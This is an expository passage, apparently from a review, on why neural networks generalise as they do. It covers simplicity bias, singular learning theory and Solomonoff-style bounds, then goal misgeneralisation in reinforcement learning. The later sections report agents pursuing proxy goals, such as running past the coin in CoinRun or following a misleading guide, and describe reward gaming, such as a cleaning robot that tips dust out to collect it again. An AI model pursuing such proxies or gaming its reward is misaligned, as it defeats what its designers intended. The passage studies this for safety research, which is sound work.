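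Another difficulty is that sparsity depends on the choice of features. The rule "green" uses only an object's colour, while "grue" also uses the date, so the theory predicts that a network will learn "green". But a simple rule can use many coordinates if the data are represented differently. For instance, whether the sum of 100 inputs is positive depends on all 100 inputs, but on only one direction in the input space.

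Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, rules of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix that reduces the input x to k numbers. The training and test distributions now have to match only on the directions that the true and learned rules use, regardless of which coordinates describe the data. This requires more data. For rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree, their bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The function g must also be restricted, because if it can alternate endlessly between 0 and 1, even rules that use a single direction can have infinite VC dimension.

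The extension removes the dependence on linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations, but Goodman's problem remains because "grue" combines colour and date nonlinearly. The theory still depends on its first premise, that some features are more basic than others.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the value of sparsity by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They fitted linear classifiers to California census data, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and tested them on data from Texas. Accuracy here is the average over the two income groups.

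| Average number of features used | Accuracy in California (held-out data) | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last four rows are almost identical on Californian data but differ by up to 9.5 percentage points in Texas. Across five random divisions of the Californian data, the standard deviation of accuracy in Texas rose from 0.02 points with 102 features to about 1 point with 701, while in California it was 0.2 points in both cases.

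The denser classifiers used features whose distributions differed more between the states, as the theory suggests. But Aaronson and colleagues compared the features one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution. The sparsity here also came from an explicit penalty, and gradient descent does not always produce it. In the linear example, the minimum-norm weights (0.3, 0.1) use both features, while feature learning produces the nearly sparse weights (0.333, 0.0015). Aaronson and colleagues leave open which algorithms find sparse rules and what role the preference for large margins plays outside the training distribution.

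## Whether simplicity predicts the function learned

In the examples so far, the function a network learns has depended on its architecture, its starting weights and how its inputs are represented. A more general argument leaves out most of these details and predicts that training finds the simplest function that fits the data. It has four steps:

1. Training chooses among the parameter settings that fit the data roughly as Bayesian updating would.
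2. Simple functions occupy more of parameter space than complicated ones.
3. Training therefore finds the simplest function that fits, and the network computes this function everywhere, including far from the training data.
4. The simplest fitting function is the one the designers intended.

Bayesian updating starts from a probability distribution over parameters, called the prior, and multiplies the probability of each parameter setting by the probability that the setting gives to the observed labels. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. The natural prior for a network is the distribution of its starting weights. If the fit has to be exact, updating amounts to drawing random weights until one draw fits the data, which is called guess and check. The chance that it returns a given function that fits the data is proportional to the function's volume, the total prior probability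 of the settings that compute it.

### Gradient descent compared with random weights that fit

For very wide networks, Bayesian updating and gradient descent can be compared exactly. Before training, the outputs of such a network follow a joint Gaussian distribution over random starts, with the covariance C introduced earlier. Bayesian updating on the labels Y gives the average prediction C(x, X)C(X, X)⁻¹Y, and gradient descent in the kernel regime gives the same formula with the NTK in place of C. If training changes only the output weights, and these start as standard normal values, the two kernels are equal and the trained networks have exactly the Bayesian distribution.

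If training changes the hidden weights, gradient descent and Bayesian updating give different results. For the earlier ReLU network with a single training example, gradient descent's predictions at 60, 90 and 120 degrees averaged 1/3, 0 and −1/6, whereas Bayesian updating predicts 0.61, 0.32 and 0.11.

For other networks the evidence is mostly experimental. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around an optimum after approaching it, and that with suitable settings these movements approximate a Bayesian posterior. This result doesn't establish which optimum SGD reaches. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how likely SGD was to find particular functions and compared this with their posterior probabilities. The posterior was the main influence on which functions SGD found, while settings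 such as the batch size and the optimiser had smaller effects.

Experiments with guess and check have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues (2022) reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed that finding to details of the initialisation and the loss, and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks. They could use at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises quickly with the size of the training set. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and estimated volumes with a technique from molecular dynamics. For many of their models, networks in most of the volume that fitted the training data did about as well on test data as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better.

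*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that training set size explains the conflict. The researchers studied three convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Counting the settings directly is impossible, so they used a random walk that moves through the settings and increasingly avoids the accuracy combinations it has visited most. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, how strongly it avoids each one shows how common that combination is. They used training sets of 30, 300 or 600 pictures of digits or clothing. Gradient descent's advantage over randomly chosen weights that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew.

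This convergence is weak evidence that the methods agree on inputs far from the data. With more examples, any two methods that fit them have less room to differ on the training distribution, so they can come to agree there without sharing a bias elsewhere.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler model and does test it in directions missing from training. The task is to recover a matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The test uses only measurements at right angles to all those in training. Fitting the training data does not determine the test measurements, but they can be predicted if the matrix has low rank. For instance, a matrix of rank one with first row (0.36, 0.48) and second row (0.48, ?) must have 0.64 as its last entry.

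The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. For activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data. In the infinite-width limit, the matrix entries become independent Gaussians, so the measured directions give no information about the others. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in one such case, a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights and suitably varied measurements.

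Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep linear network is biased towards simple matrices before training. If the true matrix has rank one, the chance that guess and check fails on the missing directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. The shape of the network can therefore affect whether training resembles Bayesian updating.

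In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability, even if training does not sample fairly within it.

### Why simple functions have more volume

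The reason is easiest to see with computer programs. Suppose a computer runs a string of 100 random bits as a program. If a 20-bit program computes some function and ignores everything after it, then 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings compute that function. Only 2⁶⁰ strings, about a million times fewer, compute a function that needs a 40-bit program.

Networks have similar redundancy. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionate share of the parameter space of a wider one.

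Untrained networks show the same bias in experiments. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found that networks with random weights are orders of magnitude more likely to compute some functions than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as it becomes harder to describe. According to the review by Pakman and colleagues, later work confirmed this pattern but found that the bias weakens and networks generalise less well when the random weights put them in a "chaotic" regime.

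Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random starting weights would land in the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs hardly change. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or nearly 12 decimal digits per parameter. Overfitted networks had smaller regions than networks that generalised well, as the argument predicts.

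However, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that solutions that generalise well can each occupy a small volume of parameter space and still be likely overall if there are enough of them.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes the link between volume and simplicity precise. Let K(w) be the average loss at parameters w minus the lowest possible average loss, and let v(ε) be the share of the prior for which K(w) is at most ε. How quickly v(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum. The table gives three examples in which each parameter is uniform between −1 and 1. Levine uses the first and last to introduce the theory.

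| K | v(ε) for small ε | Value at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| w² | √ε | 1% |
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 0.008% |
| a²b² | √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 5.6% |

The losses a² + b² and a²b² both have two parameters, but a²b² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so about 700 times as many settings are nearly optimal. In general,

v(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The coefficient is ½ for w², 1 for a² + b² and ½ for a²b², where m is 2. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters and a single best setting has λ = d/2. Networks can have much smaller coefficients, because many changes to their parameters leave the function the same.

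Watanabe proved that, with n training examples, minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to the data is

nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded in probability. Sₙ is the average loss of the true distribution on the sample. The term λ log n acts as a penalty for complexity, and the expected error on a new example is about λ/n. If two regions of parameter space fit the truth equally well and one has a coefficient lower by ½, the posterior odds in its favour grow roughly like √n.

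The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the model can represent this distribution exactly, and that some technical conditions hold. It also concerns Bayesian averages, not gradient descent. There is some evidence that the two are connected. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on a regression task and found that SGD first approached a solution with a low estimated coefficient and later moved to one with a higher coefficient, much as the posterior does when n increases.

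### Why these guarantees stop at the training distribution

K averages the loss over the training distribution, so it does not depend on the model's predictions for inputs that distribution never produces. Suppose a model predicts c + bx₁, and x₁ and the label are both always 1 in training. With squared error, K is proportional to (c + b − 1)², and every point on the line c + b = 1 has the same learning coefficient, ½. The prediction at x₁ = −1 is c − b. If c and b are independent standard normals under the prior, then c − b is independent of c + b, and its posterior has mean 0 and variance 2 after any number of examples.

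The volume around a solution includes every nearby parameter setting that agrees with it on the training distribution, however much those settings disagree on other inputs. A low learning coefficient therefore indicates that the network's behaviour on that distribution is simple, but it does not imply that the network follows one simple rule on every input, which the third step of the argument requires.

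### A bound for changing distributions

*From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, derives a bound on prediction error that does not assume a fixed distribution. The bound is modelled on Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian updating over all computer programs. In Solomonoff induction, a program's prior probability is about 2^(−k), where k is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program with the same outputs. The total prediction error exceeds the true program's error by at most the true program's Kolmogorov complexity.

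For networks, suppose that the labels are yes or no, and measure the error on each as −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, so that a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit. Choose any parameter setting w\* that predicts well and any tolerance ε. Let V be the volume of the whole prior, assumed uniform, and V(ε) the volume of settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w\* on every possible input. The Bayesian average gives the n observed labels at least V(ε)/V × 2^(−nε) times the probability that w\* gives them. Taking logarithms,

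total error ≤ total error of w\* + nε + log₂(V/V(ε)).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, even if their distribution changes halfway. A smaller tolerance reduces the second term but increases the third.

The bound is looser, however, because the volume now counts only settings that agree with w\* everywhere. In the example with c + bx₁, agreement in training restricts only c + b, while agreement everywhere also restricts c − b. If each restriction keeps 1% of the volume, the last term is 6.6 bits for agreement in training and 13.3 bits for agreement everywhere. Ruling out some inputs in advance, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound.

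The bound applies to a learner that sees the correct label after every prediction and keeps updating, so it is a weaker guarantee for a deployed network, which usually gets no such correction. Suppose half of the posterior follows the intended feature and half follows a proxy. At the first probe input, the updating learner gives the correct label a probability of ½, incurs a loss of 1 bit and then discards the proxy. If training instead draws one network from this posterior, there is a 50% chance that it follows the proxy at every probe input. If the bound's last term is 1,000 bits, all of that error may come after the distribution changes.

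The derivation also assumes Bayesian updating and does not prove that a network's prior resembles the prior over programs. Goodfire conjectures that programs can predict nearly as well as any network, since a program can simulate a network. The reverse, that networks can predict nearly as well as any program, is probably false in general, because a family of polynomials also counts as a network under the post's definition. This remains unproved for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, even though they can simulate a computer with limited time and memory.

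### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that some form of Solomonoff induction is the only known justification for learning in general. Their theorem compares a Solomonoff predictor, which has access to all the background information q that an observer possesses, with any rival predictor p. For every sequence of data x,

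loss of the Solomonoff predictor − loss of p ≤ I(p : x) + constant.

Here I(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would reduce the Solomonoff predictor's loss on x. A rival can therefore do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. The constant depends on the reference computer. The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it still holds when the distribution changes.

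But the guarantee is relative. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the Solomonoff predictor may be inaccurate, and claim only that no realistic alternative is much better. The predictor is also impossible to compute. Like Goodfire's bound, the theorem concerns total error on a sequence whose correct answers the learner sees as it goes.

Ebtekar and colleagues regard the evidence that real networks approximate Solomonoff induction as preliminary. Some researchers have trained networks on the outputs of random programs and obtained predictors that resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even these data are consistent with any behaviour on unseen inputs, so the good results must come partly from a bias that the networks had before training. It is still unknown whether volume in parameter space favours all short programs, and how this affects practical optimisers.

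### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested networks on inputs that were impossible in training. In one task, every training sequence obeyed two rules: it had equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's came first. The prompt bbaab breaks the second rule, but a network can still satisfy the first by adding one a. The table shows how often networks satisfied the unbroken rule in six such tasks, averaged over five runs. LSTM and Mamba networks process a sequence one symbol at a time.

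| Rule that can still hold | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Parentheses paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
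| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | Parentheses paired | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

Most of the results are above chance, so the networks often followed a rule that their training data did not force on them. The Transformers did badly on the first two tasks even when the prompts broke no rule, so their poor results there are not specifically failures of extrapolation. Both tasks depend on parity, which is hard for Transformers. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracies reached, so the figures somewhat overstate typical performance.

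Differences between architectures are a problem for any argument that relies on a single measure of simplicity. On the third task, the LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer all followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts, but on broken prompts they followed the first rule between 30% and 66% of the time, depending on the architecture. If all three had learned the simplest program by the same measure, they should have responded alike.

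Mészáros and colleagues also propose a version of Solomonoff induction for this situation. It considers explanations that specify what to do after every prompt, including impossible ones, and updates their weights using only the training data. Ordinary Solomonoff induction converges to the right predictions whatever prior weights it starts with. In the new version, explanations that agree on the training data keep their relative weights, so the response to an impossible prompt depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Mészáros and colleagues choose a prior that favours short programs, but the training data cannot confirm that choice.

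In support of this prior, they found that a Transformer trained on the third task first learned to put a's before b's, and only later to make their numbers equal. They argue that the first rule is simpler. This result is consistent with a preference for simplicity, although they did not calculate either rule's complexity.

### Simple by which measure?

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of how much depends on the measure. Suppose that a function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and exactly one in 19 of them sends 0 to any given value. Most people would choose f(x) = x. Another candidate is

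g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps the remainder after dividing by 19. It sends 0 to 9.

The functions f and g each belong to a class with 361 members, f to a₁x + a₀ and g to x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so belonging to a small class is no reason to prefer f. Preferring low degree is not a safe rule either, since it would exclude the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. Any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable functions.

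They solve this by replacing simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a function's description can be for someone who already has the background information q. A learner could easily select f after seeing only that 4 goes to 4, but it would need all three examples to single out g, unless its code already contained equivalent information. This explains why f is the reasonable guess for a person or a well-informed predictor. It does not show that a network's architecture and starting weights make the same functions accessible, and the minimum-degree results described earlier conflict in places with predictions based on program length.

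### Tasks that need complicated functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed a network's simplicity bias by changing its activation function. Their method represents the activation as a piecewise linear curve. An inner loop trains a new network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve performance on validation data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

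For image classification, the learned activations were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to a smooth version of it already in common use. When networks instead used regression to predict the class number of the same images, the learned activations gave clearly higher accuracy and more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations removed the gap. In tabular data, a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Accuracy peaked at low complexity for some of these datasets and at high complexity for others.

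The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, including modular addition. A single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The activation functions learned for modular addition resembled sine waves, which suit a repeating pattern. Such a pattern is complex by Teney and colleagues' measure, although a short program can produce it.

These tests used ordinary test data, but another experiment used collages of a digit and a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues. ReLU networks again relied on the digit. Teney and colleagues could shift this preference either way by changing the activation function, but to learn the activation function they needed validation data in which only one of the two images was informative. The method therefore helps designers who already know which feature they want and can collect examples that isolate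 it. Even then, networks trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the simpler feature.

### When the unintended solution is simpler

Singular learning theory makes it possible to state when a Bayesian learner would prefer such a feature. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a region around a simple, unintended solution u with one around a more complex, intended solution v. If one leaves out lower-order terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of u is

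n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n,

where ℓ is the average training loss and λ the local learning coefficient. Suppose that the unintended solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a coefficient 10 lower. The posterior then favours it until there are about 9,100 examples, and favours the intended solution after that.

If a proxy matches the intended feature in every training example, the two losses are equal and the first term disappears. The odds in favour of the unintended solution then grow like n¹⁰, so more data from the same source make the problem worse. If the intended solution has the lower coefficient, the odds favour it instead. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one.

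## Goal misgeneralisation and what the theory says about it

When a network that controls an agent relies on a proxy feature, the agent can look as if it is pursuing a goal. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy, the function that chooses its actions, so that the agent earns more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but appears to optimise a different reward, and so earns little of the reward it was trained on.

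### Wrong rewards, lost competence and wrong goals

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent scores poorly on it, whereas an agent with a badly chosen reward can score highly on the wrong measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the dust it picks up can score highly by tipping dust out and collecting it again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can happen at once, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

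Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent fails to act sensibly in the new environment. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards very bad outcomes. The usual remedies may also make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of reward and of how the world changes. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

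Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish the two failures. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any aim. If reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits better on average, the failure is goal misgeneralisation. The researchers tried the test on paths they had constructed by hand in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that headed for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. For paths that moved at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

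*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing that task if it does it well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

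### The coin game

The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

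Getting the coin in this test does not prove that an agent was seeking it, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that avoiding monsters and lava may explain the standard agent's small advantage. In one level, the standard agent reached the end and jumped up and down indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

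Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the agent completely ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues trained their own agents and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward they earned. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. But the agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

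When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, rather than at the end, in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level. Their agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no training coin had been. It was therefore enough for the training data to separate the coin from the end of the level, without covering every position.

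### Following a bad guide

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy.

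The coin agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so its reward does not signal its mistake. Here the agent received its past rewards as part of its input, and they were negative. It could have used them to recognise that it should stop following and explore, but training had rarely given it a reason to use them this way. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a loss of competence in the same agent, which got stuck when they flipped its view upside down.

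### Two policies that fit equally well

The argument from earlier sections applies directly to goal misgeneralisation. "Go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions in training, so the rewards don't distinguish them. A level with the coin behind the agent is a probe input, because the two goals require different actions there. Implicit bias and the random initialisation together determine which action the network takes.

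Several findings are what we would expect from experiments on coinciding features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a proxy even after the researchers began to vary the cheese's position within a small region around that corner. Agents can therefore rely on a proxy that is less predictive than the intended feature, as in the image experiments of Hermann and colleagues. The main results were consistent across random seeds, which suggests that the proxies had a large advantage.

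In reinforcement learning, a proxy may also have an advantage if it is achieved more often than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded only opening chests, on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, so it may be an easier objective to learn.

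These explanations came after the experiments. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account identifies when both outcomes are possible but does not predict which one training will produce. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the lack of a concise, predictive theory of training as an open problem. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are poor evidence of how common it is. They suggest taking features that never changed in training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many produce the failure.

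### How reinforcement learning differs from fitting a dataset

The theory in earlier sections assumes a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learner generates its own. For a single step, this makes little difference. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and its network outputs a score that determines the probability P of going right. A basic policy-gradient step changes the score at any state x by

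η Σₜ K(x, sₜ) Aₜ (rₜ − P(sₜ)),

where sₜ is a state the agent visited, rₜ is 1 if it went right there and 0 if it went left, and Aₜ measures how much better than expected things turned out. The kernel K again determines how far each lesson spreads to other states. Only the weights on the examples are new.

The difference matters more over many steps, because the policy determines which states appear in the sum. An agent that already runs past coins seldom turns back, so it seldom learns that turning back earns reward. An early preference can therefore keep evidence against it out of the training data.

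An agent's success can also take it outside its training distribution. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world where it could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

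Continued training sometimes corrects the error. In a simulated forest, an agent that was still learning cut down nearly every tree, earned almost no reward for a long time and eventually learned to leave enough trees standing for the forest to regrow. When Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the agent did not recover.

A second difference is that a policy acts many times in a row, so its behaviour depends on its choices at many states. An agent with an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of ten steps gets all ten right only 35% of the time. One wrong choice can trap it. On a line, an agent that goes left from position 6 and right from position 5 will move between them forever. Such a failure looks like incompetence rather than the pursuit of another goal. A network looks as if it has a wrong goal only if its errors are consistent across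 states. That is more likely if one feature, such as the direction of the end wall, determines its choices everywhere.

### Is "goal" the right word?

One could object that a network that presses "right" whenever the way is clear has a habit rather than a goal. Results from the coin game give this objection some support. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to states at the end of the level, with no clear difference when a coin was present. But when the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the position the critic rated highest. The actor had apparently learned "move right" while the critic had learned "be at the wall", so no single goal describes the whole system.

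Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues reply that they use "goal" to summarise behaviour, without implying that the agent wants or plans anything. The description is useful if it predicts what the agent will do on levels it has never seen, and "reach the right-hand end" does so despite new obstacles and enemies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger notion, internally represented goals, which include learned representations that function as a reward estimate without being an explicit one. Evidence of a behavioural goal is not necessarily evidence of an internal one, and the evidence from the coin agents is mostly behavioural.

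### The coin game in one dimension

Levine reduces the question to a problem, numbered MAIS-08, that is small enough for a theorem. The agent and coin are on a line. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of training episodes. The task is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network follows the proxy at a probe state where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different actions. The answer should depend on ε, the network's width and the numerical encoding of the state. Because the network imitates a fixed set of correct actions, the problem avoids the complications that arise when an agent generates its own training data.

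According to Levine, it is a theorem that the encoding, not the initialisation, determines which function a linear policy learns far from its training data. The same holds in the standard infinite-width limits, provided that training converges in the sense their theorems assume. For networks of finite width, the problem is open at every ε, including zero, even with two hidden units. No solution appears to have been published by early December 2026.

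#### Why the starting weights stop mattering

This differs from the kernel formula, in which the random initial function f₀ permanently affects predictions away from the data. The difference comes from the loss, as a simple encoding shows.

Let the input be (ac, 1), where c is +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and a is a scale chosen by the designer. A positive score means "move right". If ε is zero and the coin is always at the right-hand end, every training input is (a, 1) and the correct action is always "right". Each gradient step adds a multiple of (a, 1) to the weights. After training has added s(a, 1) in total, the score at the probe (−a, 1) is

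initial score + s(1 − a²).

With squared loss, s stops growing once the network fits the labels, so the initial score can still determine the sign. This is a small version of the random term in the kernel formula. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so s grows without limit and the initial score becomes negligible. The agent then ends up moving right, away from the coin, if a is below 1, and goes to the coin if a is above 1. The starting weights determine the direction only when a is exactly 1. More generally, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction from any starting point.

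Training can take a very long time to approach the limit. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0), which favours the coin. With a = 0.8 and squared loss, the score at the probe ends at −0.76, so the agent keeps going left to the coin. With logistic loss, the score turns positive after about 53 units of time (steps multiplied by step size), and the agent then goes right. With a = 0.95, this change takes about 150 million units. The starting weights could therefore still matter in a training run of realistic length when two features are nearly equal.

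If ε is positive, some training examples have the coin on the left. With this encoding, the maximum-margin weights are then proportional to (1, 0) for any a, so the agent eventually follows the coin. This can take a long time if the conflicting examples are rare, as in the two-feature example.

#### What changes with width

Very wide networks in the kernel regime give the same answer in this example. For the two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, training changes the score at the probe by a growing multiple of K(probe, training input), which has the same sign as 1 − a². But the kernel approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and training on the logistic loss makes them grow without bound. The width therefore has to be taken to infinity before the training time. For networks that learn features, the theorem of Chizat and Bach described earlier assumes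 that the shape of the function converges.

With two hidden units, the starting weights can permanently affect the policy. Let a = 2, so that a linear policy always ends up going to the coin. Suppose one ReLU unit is above zero on the training input (2, 1) and has a positive output weight. As it grows, its weights turn towards (2, 1), and it eventually switches off at the probe (−2, 1). Suppose the other unit starts with weights (−1, 0), so it is off on the training input, receives no gradient and never changes. At the probe, its value is 2. If its output weight started at 0.5, the final score is 1 and the agent moves right. If it started at −0.5, the score is −1 and the agent goes to the coin. In the infinite-width kernel limit, no unit moves far enough to switch off in this way.

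This case is easy because there is only one distinct training input. In the full problem, the agent and coin can be in many positions, and each unit can switch on or off at different states during training. Even a complete solution to the full problem would cover only imitation by a small network. Levine also notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not adopt it as their goal in deployment, and that predicting an agent's goal from its training process would be an important advance.

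### Training on the worst levels

Designers don't need to predict the implicit bias if they train on situations where the proxy fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such situations automatically. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the return the policy gets. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across levels. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret.

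The first of their two theorems concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within δ of the best. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy can lose more than C of the true return on it. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction δ of the training mix, then training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing, that policy's average return in deployment falls short of the best by more than βC.

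For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and a proxy-following policy earns 0 on those and 1 on the rest, its average is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce this policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and does not model the implicit bias that would make it likely.

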